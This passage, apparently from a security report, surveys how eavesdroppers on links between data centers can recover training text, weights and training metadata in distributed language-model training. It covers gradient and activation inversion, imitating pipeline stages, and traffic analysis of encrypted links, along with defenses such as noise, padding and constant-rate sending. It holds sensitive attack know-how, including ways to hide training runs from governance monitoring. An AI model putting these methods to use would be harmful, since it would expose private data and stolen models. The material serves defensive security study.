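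Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, prove that if an update has fewer independent values than the data has unknown values, some tiny changes to the data leave the update exactly the same. An attacker then can't determine the original data exactly from the update alone. The proof assumes that the update changes smoothly with the data and that its number of independent values stays constant for data close to the original.

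Zhang and colleagues caution that this result doesn't rule out an accurate approximation or an attack that uses other information. In the image attack, for example, the attacker reduced a batch of 16 photographs from 786,432 numbers to 49,152 by assuming that neighboring pixels were similar. The result is also less useful for text, because a tiny change to a token's vector doesn't produce another token.

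Yue and colleagues go further and conjecture that some attack will always work unless the update contains almost no information about the data. That seems too strong, because a message encrypted with a public key contains all the information needed to identify the original, yet nobody can practically extract it without the private key. But compression offers no comparable reason to expect that extraction will remain impractical.

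### Details that arrive later

Error feedback delays much of what compression leaves out. Let Δₜ be a site's true update in round t, cₜ the compressed message and eₜ the part it keeps for later. Then eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + Δₜ − cₜ. If the site starts with nothing left over, adding up T rounds gives

c₁ + … + c_T = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_T) − e_T.

An eavesdropper who adds up the messages therefore gets the sum of the true updates, minus what the site is still withholding. In SparseLoCo, withheld values shrink over time, and one that stays unsent for 14 rounds loses about half its size.

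This helps an attacker most when a site trains repeatedly on the same small data set. Each message then reveals another part of a similar update, and adding the messages together restores detail that any single one lacks. In pretraining, the delayed values arrive mixed with updates from new text, so the sum is more precise but covers far more data. The 2024 study's matching attack used one gradient at a time, so its results don't show what an attacker could learn from a series of messages.

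### When one layer is enough

An attacker may not need most of the update. DAGER uses the gradients of two attention matrices, which in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 contain about 34 million values, or 0.5 percent of the model. Withholding the other 99.5 percent of the gradient wouldn't affect the attack, provided the attacker has the few weights DAGER requires.

She may not need all of those two matrices. If a batch has 400 tokens, any 400 independent columns of each gradient span the same space as all 4,096 columns, so in exact arithmetic about a tenth of each matrix could be enough. A tap on one link of a four-site ring catches a single site's own gradient for a quarter of the weights, and that might include enough of each matrix.

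Hiding the first layers wouldn't necessarily protect the data. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) recovered training text from various intermediate layers of language models and concluded that most modules, and even parts of modules, are at risk. Yue and colleagues found a similar weakness in Soteria, a defense for image models that distorts the data representation in one chosen layer. Their attack produced images close to the originals even at Soteria's strongest published setting, 80 percent pruning.

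A developer who compresses updates and finds that DAGER fails has ruled out only that attack at that compression setting. Another attack might account for the compression or use different layers. To rule out future attacks, the developer needs a limit on what the updates can reveal that holds for any attack method. Carefully calibrated noise can provide such a limit.

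## What leaks when the model's layers are divided between sites?

When sites divide the layers, an eavesdropper who can read the traffic gets a separate vector for every token and can often turn these vectors back into text. To do this well, she needs a close copy of the layers before the link she has tapped. She can download one if the sites are fine-tuning a public model, but not if they are pretraining from secret starting weights. The model's weights don't cross the link, but the traffic can help her reproduce them.

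### One vector for each token

Pipeline stages exchange an activation and a backward signal for every token. Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues point out in *SENTINEL* (2026) that the stages pass these on without combining them, whereas data parallelism combines the replicas' gradients. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights using pipeline stages, on up to 176 machines.

Large batches therefore give little protection, because each additional token gives the eavesdropper another vector to read. With a batch of 4 million tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192, the gradient of one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix combines all the tokens into 67 million numbers, while the activations at one boundary contain 33 billion, 8,192 for each token.

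Developers usually average the loss over the batch, which makes each backward signal smaller but doesn't mix it with the others. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) averaged the loss over 256 documents, and the backward signals still helped to reveal individual tokens. The attacker in their study can be an eavesdropper on the link.

### Different texts give different activations

Each activation mixes a token with the ones before it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that this mixing almost never destroys information. If a model starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent, the probability that two different texts produce the same final vector is zero.

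The proof treats the distance between the two texts' vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. It can't be zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that give the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move them into it.

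The proof doesn't cover the rounding that real computers do, so the researchers also looked for matching vectors directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 texts and found no matches.

Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, works through the text in order:

1. The attacker tries a token in the first position, runs it through her copy of the layers, and compares the result with the activation she observed.
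2. She tries other tokens until one matches, using gradients to decide which to try next.
3. She keeps the matching token and repeats the search at the next position.

On GPT-2, SipIt recovered all 100 test texts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. It also recovered every test text from a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each, but took about 550 seconds for 10 tokens. At that rate, a batch of 4 million tokens would take about seven years on one GPU. The search is practical for selected passages, but recovering all the text would take many GPUs or a faster method.

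SipIt needs the activations at every position of a known layer and the weights of all layers up to that one. A tap supplies the activations but not the weights. The final vector alone identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from it to future work. The search still works if the error in the activations is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

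### Training a model to invert the activations

Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) describe a faster attack on pipeline training in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*. They divided a public model into six stages and fine-tuned it on private text for five passes. The participant running the third stage did its work honestly but tried to recover the text from the activations it received.

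1. The attacker runs public text through the early layers of the original public model and records the activations.
2. It trains a second model, the inverter, to turn these activations back into the text.
3. It gives the inverter the activations from the private fine-tuning run.

The attack doesn't require the third stage to do anything unusual, so someone who tapped the link into that stage and knew which public model the run started from could carry it out too.

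The private text included randomly generated personal records. The table shows how many details the inverter recovered exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Fine-tuned model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Birthdays | Street addresses | Long random identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 100% | 56% | 17% |
| Bloom, 7 billion weights | 62% | 42% | 99% | 57% | 4% |
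| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 42% | 16% | 95% | 41% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues give 62 percent as the email result for GPT2-XL in their introduction, but for Bloom in their detailed results. Prompting the fine-tuned models to repeat the same email addresses had a success rate of at most 18 percent, so the activations revealed details that the finished models did not readily repeat.

The attack depends on fine-tuning leaving the early layers almost unchanged. Dai and colleagues found that activations in those layers pointed in nearly the same direction before and after fine-tuning. In the last layers, the cosine similarity was lower but still above 0.5, and recovery was worse. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, had already identified the closeness of the fine-tuned weights to the public ones as a weakness of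 fine-tuning across a split model.

The attack failed when the inverter came from a different model family. On the personal records with GPT2-XL, an inverter built like GPT-2 had a perplexity of 4, compared with 117 for one built like Mistral and 410 for one built like Qwen2.5. For Bloom, perplexity rose from 17 with a matching inverter to over 7,000 with a mismatched one. The mismatched inverters had done well on the public text used to train them, so an attacker might not notice the problem until she tried private activations. But she should be able to avoid it by building the inverter from the same family as the original public model, which she needs anyway.

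### Pretraining from secret weights

These results concern the fine-tuning of public models. If a developer pretrains from secret weights, an eavesdropper has no copy of the early layers, so they can't run SipIt or produce training examples for an inverter. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that inversion attacks need the weights of the layers between the text and the tapped link.

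The eavesdropper might not need them if she knew some of the training text and could match it to its activations. In the same study, the researchers trained a small decoder on about 1,100 pairs of activations and tokens from their own system, and it was less accurate at deeper layers. The early layers keep changing during pretraining, so an eavesdropper would have to keep retraining such a decoder on new examples.

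Even without known text, she could spot repeated openings. Two sequences in the same batch that begin with the same words produce the same activations until their words differ, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness in training. She could perhaps guess the most common openings from how often they occur. No one appears to have tested how much text she could recover this way.

As with gradients, she could also store the activations and invert them later if she obtained a copy of the early layers from around the same time, for example from a backup sent between sites.

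### What the backward signals add

Chen and colleagues point out that a language model's labels are its input text shifted by one position, so anything that reveals the labels also reveals the input. The backward signals carry information about the labels because they depend on how the prediction differed from the correct token.

Let h be the final vector at one position, E_v the output table's row for token v, and p_v the probability the model gives that token. If the model compares h directly with each row, the backward signal at that point is

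∂L/∂h = Σ p_v E_v − E_next,

where E_next is the row of the correct next token. Reversing the sign gives a vector that points towards the correct token and away from what the model expected.

Suppose the rows for "cat", "sat" and "dog" are (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The correct token is "sat". The weighted average of the rows is (0.8, 0.9, 0.8), and subtracting the row for "sat" gives the backward signal, (0.8, −0.1, −0.2). Reversing its signs gives (−0.8, 0.1, 0.2). The dot product of this reversed signal is 0.3 with the row for "sat", −0.6 with "cat" and −1.4 with "dog", so an eavesdropper with the table would correctly choose "sat". At an earlier boundary, the layers in between distort the signal, but some of this pattern remains.

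Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 12 layers, then froze it and recorded the traffic for 256 documents of 32 tokens each. They compared two attackers, which both considered 32 candidate tokens at each position and used their copy of the early layers to check which ones fitted the activations. One attacker chose all the candidates from the activations, while the other chose half of them from the backward signals.

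| Layers before the link | Attacker's copy of them | Tokens, activations only | Tokens, both signals | Whole documents, activations only | Whole documents, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.4% | 98.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| 3 | Fine-tuned | 97.8% | 98.7% | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 6 | Public | 94.2% | 97.4% | 13.7% | 37.8% |
| 6 | Fine-tuned | 94.8% | 98.3% | 20.2% | 58.6% |

With the public copy of six layers, the backward signals raised token accuracy by about three percentage points but nearly tripled the number of perfectly recovered documents. A single wrong token makes a document imperfect, so a small gain in token accuracy can greatly increase the number of perfect documents. If errors were independent, a token accuracy of 94.2 percent would give about 15 percent perfect documents, and 97.4 percent would give about 43 percent.

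The gain disappeared when the attacker used another document's backward signals. Without activations, the backward signals revealed about half of the tokens. Rounding the signals to 8 bits or adding moderate noise hardly reduced the gain.

### Decoys that the backward signals expose

A data owner might try to hide private text by mixing decoys with it. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) studied a system that did this. The owner ran the first and last layers, and an untrusted machine ran the rest. Each message from the owner contained 32 real vectors and 48 decoys, which the owner had also compressed, randomly rotated and blurred with noise. The system had passed an earlier evaluation that tested only these messages.

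The owner's loss ignored the decoys, so each decoy's backward signal was exactly zero. Anyone who could read the backward signals could discard the 48 vectors with zeros and keep the 32 real ones, without having any weights or training an attack model. This worked on all 4,096 messages in each of nine runs.

Knowing which vectors were real did not reveal much text, because the owner's other protections still hid most of the content. The attack correctly identified only about one more token in a hundred than always guessing the most common token, which was right 5 to 6 percent of the time. Limiting the size of each backward signal and adding noise to it removed the zeros that showed which vectors were real, and raised the loss by about 0.01. That test used a version with fewer layers on the untrusted machine, and the researchers did not test attacks that combine observations from many training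 steps.

### Compression and noise between stages

Compressing the activations may not hide the text from someone who knows the compression method. In the *LLM-Attack Suite* experiments, Politis and Pappas reduced GPT-2's activations from 768 numbers to between 64 and 256. The attacker adjusted guessed token vectors until they produced the same compressed message. On average, the attacker recovered about 60 percent of tokens after the first layer, a peak of 67 to 69 percent after the second, and about 20 percent after the eleventh.

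Very regular text is also easier to recover. A simpler attack on uncompressed activations recovered 63 percent of tokens from Wikipedia and 65 percent from computer code, but every token from artificial medical notes written from templates. The result on those notes doesn't show how well the attack would work on real medical records.

Another defense, secret mixup, blends each real activation with one from an earlier batch. It reduced the share of documents the attacker recovered perfectly to at most 1.5 percent, but the attacker still recovered 83 to 91 percent of tokens. A developer who counted only perfectly recovered documents would think the text was safe. The blending also made the model's predictions worse, raising perplexity by 27 to 32 percent.

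Noise can stop the attacks, but *What Does the Server See?* (2026) reports that it protected the activations of two small models only when it was strong enough to ruin their accuracy. Those tests added noise to models that were already trained. A model trained with noise might tolerate more of it.

### Recomputing a fine-tuned stage

An eavesdropper could also use the backward signals to recover the weights of a fine-tuned model, because a weight's gradient is the layer's input multiplied by the error at the layer's output. For a middle stage, the input arrives over one link as activations and the output error over the next as backward signals.

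An eavesdropper who taps both links and has the stage's starting weights can therefore repeat the site's computation. She runs the recorded activations through her copy of the stage, backpropagates the recorded signals to get the weight gradients, and applies the same optimizer step to get the weights for the next batch. If several replicas share the stage, she needs either the traffic from all of them or their averaged gradient.

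This takes much more computation than replaying weight gradients, because she has to redo the stage's forward and backward passes. That may be feasible for a short fine-tuning run. To copy the first and last stages, she would have to recover the text, because the first stage takes text as input and the last needs the labels.

If she recovers most of the text, she may not need to replay anything, because she could fine-tune the public model on that text and probably get a similar model after tapping only one link. There appears to be no published test of either approach using intercepted pipeline traffic.

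### Imitating a stage with unknown weights

When the starting weights are secret, an eavesdropper can't repeat the site's calculations, but she can train an imitation of a stage on its recorded inputs and outputs. The imitation doesn't need the same weights as the original, as long as it gives nearly the same outputs.

The traffic provides many examples to learn from. If a model has 100 billion weights, a hidden dimension of 8,192 and eight equal stages, each stage has 12.5 billion weights. One batch of 4 million tokens then supplies 33 billion output numbers per stage, or about 2.6 for every weight. The backward signals also show how changes in the stage's input would affect its output. Ordinary training gives the model only one correct token to predict at each position, so learning from 8,192 output numbers at each position might need much less text.

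The attack would still take substantial computation and storage. For each token, training an imitation of the same size takes about as much computation as the original site used. If all eight imitations needed a tenth of the tokens in the original run, training them would take about a tenth of the computation used to train the model. Storing the inputs and outputs of one stage for 10 billion tokens at 16 bits per value would take 328 TB. Whether the attack would take fewer resources than training a model independently depends on how many tokens she would need, which is unknown.

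A stage also changes during training, so examples recorded at different steps come from slightly different versions of it. An eavesdropper would do better to record near the end, when the learning rate is usually low. If the sites later use the same links to answer users' questions, the weights stay fixed, so all the examples come from the same version.

The first and last stages are harder to imitate because she sees only one side of each. Small errors in the imitations could also add up when she joins them, and she might have to train the assembled model further.

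Direct evidence is scarce. Politis and Pappas include a tool for imitating a server's layers in their suite, but their main experiments measure text recovery. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attackers who use limited data to imitate another party's layers and find out whether an example was in the training set. That may require a much less accurate imitation than building a working language model would.

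### Unextractable Protocol Models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related threat to models that many participants train together, each holding only one stage. A dishonest participant could leave and rejoin under different names until it had collected every stage. To prevent this, the system repeatedly changes the weights so that stages collected at different times don't fit together.

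Suppose one stage ends with a weight of 2 and the next begins with a weight of 3, so together they multiply a number by 6. The system multiplies the first weight by 5 and divides the second by 5, giving 10 and 0.6, whose product is still 6. Later it halves the first and doubles the second, giving 5 and 1.2. Someone who combines the 10 from the earlier version with the 1.2 from the later one gets 12 instead of 6.

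In a real model, V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U is the first of the next. The system picks a random invertible matrix T and replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The two changes cancel because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. The system normally chooses an orthogonal T, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so repeated changes don't cause large rounding errors.

After 10,000 such changes, two models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights worked almost exactly as before at 32-bit precision. Making a change every 30 seconds while a model answered questions added an estimated 3 percent to the running time, 0.1 percent to the traffic and 10 percent to GPU memory use. During training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6 percent to the running time. The training tests used the Muon optimizer. The method doesn't work directly with AdamW, because the system can't convert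 AdamW's running average of squared gradients to match the changed weights.

To simulate an attack, the researchers then combined layers from different times in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and trained the result on ordinary text. Its perplexity started above 60,000, about as bad as with random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train a new model to that level. For a target of 17, the figure was about 80 percent.

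These percentages don't apply to a wiretapper, who normally has the activations but no weights. The attacker in the experiment had a complete set of mismatched weights and did not use recorded activations to realign them.

An eavesdropper may also be able to read the random matrices. One stage generates T and sends it to the next over the network, and Long and colleagues assume that this connection is secure. If it isn't, and she records every matrix, she can undo all the changes and then invert the activations or train an imitation as if the system had never changed the weights.

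If she missed some of the matrices, she could try to calculate their combined effect from activations that the same text produced before and after the gap. If X is the earlier activations and X′ the later ones, then X′ = XT̂, where T̂ is the product of the missing matrices. She can solve for T̂ exactly if X contains as many linearly independent vectors as the hidden dimension and the model hasn't otherwise changed. Long and colleagues consider repeated inputs too rare for this to be practical. During training, the weights also change between the two recordings, so the answer would be only approximate.

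## What can be inferred from traffic that stays encrypted?

Encryption hides the weights, updates and text in the messages, but usually not when the sites communicate or how much they send. An eavesdropper can often use the timing to measure the gap between synchronization rounds quite accurately. She can use the volume to estimate the model's size, but only within a wide range. She may also notice failures and new phases of training. No one appears to have published a test of these inferences on an encrypted link between data centers, so the evidence comes from inside single data centers and from small wireless experiments.

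### What encryption leaves visible

What a tap shows depends on where the encryption happens.

| Where the encryption happens | Addresses visible | Sizes and times visible |
|---|---|---|
| In the application, for example TLS, which secure websites use | The communicating machines | Packets of each connection |
| In an IPsec tunnel between two sites | The gateways at each end | Packets in the tunnel, with all connections mixed |
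| On a single link, with MACsec | The devices at each end of the link | Packets on the link, with all connections mixed |
| In optical equipment that also encrypts the gaps between packets | None | None, because the signal never pauses |

Meier, Lenders and Vanbever (2022), in *ditto*, point out that companies can't physically guard long cables against taps, so Amazon, Microsoft and OVH encrypt such links with MACsec. On a MACsec link, an eavesdropper sees training traffic mixed with everything else the two sites exchange. Each update spans many packets, so she adds up the packet sizes to find the volume of a round.

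### From volume to model size

If V is the number of bytes that cross the link in one direction in a round, then

number of weights = 8V / (b × c),

where b is the average number of bits sent per weight and c is the number of full copies of the update that cross the link. The eavesdropper can measure V, but she has to guess b and c. Suppose she counts 200 GB per round.

| What the 200 GB might be | Weights in the model |
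|---|---|
| Three copies at 16 bits, one for each of three other sites | 33 billion |
| One copy at 32 bits | 50 billion |
| An all-reduce among four sites in a ring, at 16 bits | 67 billion |
| One copy at 16 bits | 100 billion |
| One copy at 4 bits | 400 billion |
| One of 36 equal fragments at 16 bits | 3.6 trillion |
| One copy at SparseLoCo's sparsest setting | About 15 trillion |

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates bandwidth for both 16-bit and 4-bit exchanges, so the fourfold gap between estimates of 100 and 400 billion parameters is realistic. An eavesdropper who knew roughly how much computing power the sites had could probably rule out the largest estimates.

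Other traffic adds to the uncertainty because backups and users' questions may share the link. Packet headers and retransmissions also add to the total. Avesani and colleagues distinguish a tensor's size from the traffic it produces, which also depends on the communication procedure and the network's layout.

She can narrow the range by comparing different kinds of transfer. A rejoining site downloads a full copy of the model, including AdamW's running averages, which takes 12 bytes per weight if each value has 32 bits. That is 1.2 TB for a model with 100 billion weights and 4.8 TB for one with 400 billion. If she recognized one such download, she could use its size to determine whether the 200 GB rounds used 16 or 4 bits per weight.

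An observer can learn very little about the model's design from traffic volume. A deep, narrow model and a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights produce equally large updates. A mixture-of-experts model with that many weights does too, even though it uses only some of them for each token, because the sites still have to synchronize all of them.

If the sites exchange activations instead, the volume depends on the number of tokens and the hidden dimension, not on the number of weights. The same traffic could come from 4 million tokens with a hidden dimension of 8,192 or 2 million with a hidden dimension of 16,384.

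### Rounds, pauses and new phases

DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges should appear as regular bursts of traffic. The time between the starts of consecutive bursts is the length of a round. If bursts arrive every 30 minutes for 50 days, the eavesdropper counts 2,400 rounds. She doesn't know how many local steps each round contains or how many rounds the developer has planned, so she can't tell what share of the run is complete.

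Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes a model one fragment at a time. This makes the rounds harder to see because, as Douillard and colleagues note, it lowers the peaks of the traffic bursts. If the fragments differ in size, the sequence of sizes repeats once per cycle, and an eavesdropper could use that to find the length of a cycle. If the fragments are equal, she might mistake each one for a complete update and greatly underestimate the model's size.

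She can estimate how much text the model has processed if she also knows how many chips are working on it, perhaps from the sites' power use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second for 50 days. Then C is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, which means 29 trillion tokens if the model has 100 billion weights and 7 trillion if it has 400 billion, so uncertainty about the model's size makes her estimate of the text uncertain too.

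A missing or late burst may mean that something has broken. Rahman cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Not every failure would show on a long-distance link, since a site might replace a faulty machine between rounds. Maintenance or tests of the model can also cause pauses. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a failure should be easier to recognize, because one site stops sending while the others continue, and the returning site then downloads a full copy.

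Changes in the traffic pattern could also indicate a new phase of training. If the volume of each round stays the same but the gap between rounds doubles, the sites may have switched to larger batches or more local steps, or may have lost half their chips. A move from pretraining to reinforcement learning would probably be easier to recognize, because exchanges of similar size in both directions would be replaced by large broadcasts in one direction, with much smaller amounts of text coming back. These are only likely explanations, since an observer can't decrypt the messages to check them.

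All of these inferences depend on training traffic being regular. In *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding*, Long, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed a recording of a real training run on 256 GPUs, for a model with 18 billion weights. They found 65,870 cases of data flows competing for the same links, but only 1,488 distinct patterns among them. They classed 98.82 percent of the recording as steady, meaning sending rates hardly changed. They also warn that traffic in public clouds with many different customers has fewer repeating patterns. The same might be true of a shared long-distance link.

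### Reconstructing training from flow records

The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built to find faults in customers' training jobs. A cloud provider can't normally see how its customers have set up their training, but *LLMPrism* shows that the provider can work out much of this from flow records, which summarize the traffic between pairs of machines. Each record gives a flow's start time, duration, size, source, destination and the switches it passed through, but none of its contents.

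LLMPrism first identifies which GPUs belong to the same job. GPUs in different jobs don't communicate, so it groups all GPUs linked by any flow within one minute. Some GPUs communicate only inside their own machine, where the switches can't observe the traffic, so LLMPrism then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 training jobs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people running the jobs.

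Next, it divides each pair's traffic into training steps using change-point detection. Suppose the gaps between flows are 2, 3, 2, 900, 3 and 2 milliseconds. The long gap suggests that one step has ended and another has begun. After each flow, the method calculates the probability that the pattern has just changed and marks a new step if that probability exceeds 95 percent.

LLMPrism can then tell whether two GPUs are dividing the data or the layers:

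1. It counts the different flow sizes within each step. Pipeline stages send activations in flows of equal size, while gradient exchanges usually break up into flows of several sizes.
2. If a pair typically has one flow size per step, LLMPrism labels it as pipeline parallelism. Otherwise, it labels it as data parallelism.
3. It corrects mistakes by using the fact that data-parallel GPUs form groups. If A shares data-parallel traffic with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same group.

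Jiang and colleagues tested this on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, for which they knew the true setup. With one minute of records, the first two steps labeled 96 percent of pairs correctly, and the third raised this to 100 percent.

Finally, LLMPrism reconstructs a timeline for each GPU by treating the end of the data-parallel traffic as the end of a training step. One such timeline, from a separate job with 1,024 GPUs, had an error of at most 0.3 percent when compared with measurements taken inside the training program.

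These results show how much the sizes and times of transfers can reveal when the observer can tell the machines apart. The provider had a list of its GPUs and their addresses, a map of the network, and records from switches inside the data center. Someone who taps an encrypted tunnel between two sites may see only the two gateways, in which case she can't group the GPUs or compare flow sizes between pairs of them. Traffic from the local steps of a DiLoCo run also never crosses her link, so she can't tell how each site divides its own work.

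LLMPrism's change-point detection needs only the gaps between transmissions, so it should still work for an eavesdropper. It might even be easier with DiLoCo, whose bursts can be many minutes apart. But all the jobs in the accuracy test were training jobs, so the test doesn't show that LLMPrism could pick out training from a mixture of backups, video and other traffic.

### Tests on encrypted wireless links

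A few studies have tried to identify a model from encrypted traffic in federated learning, where devices send their updates over a radio link. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) is an initial exploration. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) then recorded Wi-Fi traffic from a laptop, a MacBook and a small Nvidia computer, and used a classifier to try to distinguish convolutional networks, which mostly process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences.

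The classifier scored 0.98 to 0.99 from about five minutes of traffic on the F1 measure, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. Scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 when the test included unfamiliar types of model. The classifier could see each device's address. The choice of data also helped it, because the convolutional networks trained on images and the recurrent ones on sequences. It may therefore have recognized the task or the size of the model as much as its architecture. Models within one family, such as two kinds of image classifier, were much harder to separate.

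A later study, *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), worked without most of the packet information. In 5G networks, the base station broadcasts unencrypted instructions about which device may send and how much. *FLINT* used only these instructions to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the family that includes most language models, with an average F1 score of 0.930. A simpler classifier based on summary statistics scored 0.834, so the timing of the rounds added useful information beyond the volume of traffic.

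FLINT also showed that changing a device's identifier may not hide the device. In one test, three devices used eight temporary identifiers over about ten minutes, and an algorithm matched all eight to the right devices from the times and directions of their transmissions. The algorithm relied on the fact that a device has only one identifier at a time and that a new one usually appears soon after the old one disappears.

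But the classifier handled unfamiliar traffic badly. When set to reject low-confidence predictions, it rejected only 11.1 percent of the traffic that belonged to none of the three families and labeled the rest as one of the models it was trained to recognize. An eavesdropper on a busy link would therefore get many false alarms.

She would learn little about a large language model from even a perfect classifier of this kind, because she could already assume it was a transformer. Neither study tried to recover the number of layers or the hidden dimension.

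### Recognizing that training is taking place

Governments and researchers interested in regulating AI have asked whether traffic can expose an undeclared training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes identifying large runs by their communication patterns, measured at the chips or at network switches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. Those classifiers could also use power consumption and measurements from inside the machines, and their accuracy fell when training was spread over several providers.

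Rahman is more doubtful about monitoring the internet for training. In Rahman's simulations, sites with the computing power of 16 H100 chips or fewer could take part in a very large run while sending less than 40 megabits per second. The average American household connection uploads at 57 megabits per second. A developer with some spare capacity could add random delays, vary the sending rate or insert pauses without slowing the training. Rahman calls for more research but thinks those who want to hide have the advantage. This assessment applies to small sites that try to look ordinary. Two large data centers exchanging 200 GB every half hour would stand out much more.

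Purim, Oliveira and de Souza (2026), in *Metadata privacy and obliviousness in distributed learning via a bulletin board*, list six things that metadata can reveal about participants: which messages come from the same participant, who exchanges messages with whom, when each participant is active, how much each contributes, what role each plays, and how the activity relates to outside events. In their example, a hospital sends an encrypted update whenever it finishes evaluating a new patient, so someone watching the emergency entrance could match arrivals to updates. A developer's traffic might reveal something similar if it stopped a few weeks before each product launch. Purim and colleagues derived the list by analysis and didn't measure how well an attacker could draw any of these conclusions.

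### When the length of a message depends on its contents

Some compression methods could leak a little more, because the length of a compressed message can depend on its contents. Meier and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers inferred the contents of encrypted internet calls from packet sizes, volume or timing. No one appears to have tested this on training traffic, so the possibility of a leak there is an inference from how compression works.

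If sites encode updates using fewer bits for zeros than for other values, an eavesdropper who knew the method could work out the share of zeros from the length of an encrypted update alone. Suppose sites round most of their update values to zero, then use one bit for each zero and three bits for every other value. If 90 percent of the values are zero, the average is 1.2 bits per value, and an update for 100 billion weights takes 15 GB. If only 80 percent are zero, the average is 1.4 bits and the update takes 17.5 GB. If the format always used 4 bits per value, the length would not depend on the share of zeros.

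The sparse patches used in reinforcement learning have the same property, because they contain only the weights that changed. At six bytes per changed weight, a patch for this model takes 6 GB if 1 percent of the weights changed and 3 GB if 0.5 percent did. Steadily shrinking patches might mean that the developer was lowering the learning rate, though other changes in training could also shrink them.

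The total length can't reveal much about the training text. There are about 2.5 billion possible lengths between 15 and 17.5 GB, so knowing the exact length gives the eavesdropper at most about 31 bits of information, less than the 34 bits needed to specify two arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. If the sites compress each layer separately and she can tell the pieces apart, she gets a length for every layer and might see which parts of the model are changing most.

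### Hiding sizes and times

Merging all traffic into one tunnel hides the individual machines and uses little extra bandwidth, but it leaves the total volume visible. Other traffic in the tunnel partly hides the training traffic. Suppose this other traffic varies randomly by about 5 gigabits per second, and each synchronization round adds 5 for a few minutes. A single round would be hard to notice, but if rounds come at regular intervals, an eavesdropper can line up 100 of them and average. Averaging n unrelated measurements reduces their spread by a factor of the square root of n, so the random variation shrinks to about 0.5 and the training traffic stands out clearly. Irregular intervals would make this harder.

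Padding adds meaningless bytes to a message to disguise its length. Purim and colleagues padded messages to a multiple of 1,024 bytes, which added only 1.4 percent to the data in their test with a small image classifier. The same padding would hide almost nothing about the size of a 200 GB update, since 1,024 bytes hold only 512 weights at 16 bits each. Padding every update to 400 GB would double both the traffic and an eavesdropper's estimate of the model's size, but she is already more uncertain than that because she doesn't know the weights' precision.

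Padding also leaves the timing unchanged. When the FLINT team compressed updates where possible and padded them to 5 or 10 MB, the classifier still identified 79.8 percent of samples correctly. This defense increased traffic by 14 to 89 percent. It fully protected convolutional networks padded to 5 MB but had no effect on recurrent networks at either size.

Sending at a constant rate hides size and timing. In a system called ditto, a switch at the edge of each site sends packets in a fixed, repeating pattern of sizes. It pads real packets to fit the pattern and sends dummy packets when there is nothing real to send. Encryption makes real and dummy packets look alike. Meier and colleagues tested ditto on a 100-gigabit-per-second link and found almost no loss of performance with up to 70 gigabits per second of real traffic. According to APNIC's *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs*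 (2022), heavier loads slow the real traffic but don't expose the real traffic's pattern.

The choice of packet sizes affects how much traffic padding and dummy packets add. In one example from the ditto paper, a quarter of the packets are 500 bytes, a quarter are 1,000 and half are 1,500. Padding them all to 1,500 bytes would add 33 percent to the traffic. Repeating the sizes 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 requires no padding, but it requires more dummy packets if the real ones arrive in a different order.

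*RFC 9347* (Hopps) specifies a similar method for IPsec tunnels that sends packets of one size at a constant rate. To waste less space, it can combine several small packets into one or split a large packet across several. The documentation for strongSwan, an IPsec program, covers this mode in *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*.

The overhead for training across sites depends mainly on how bursty the real traffic is. The table assumes that a site sends a 200 GB update every 30 minutes.

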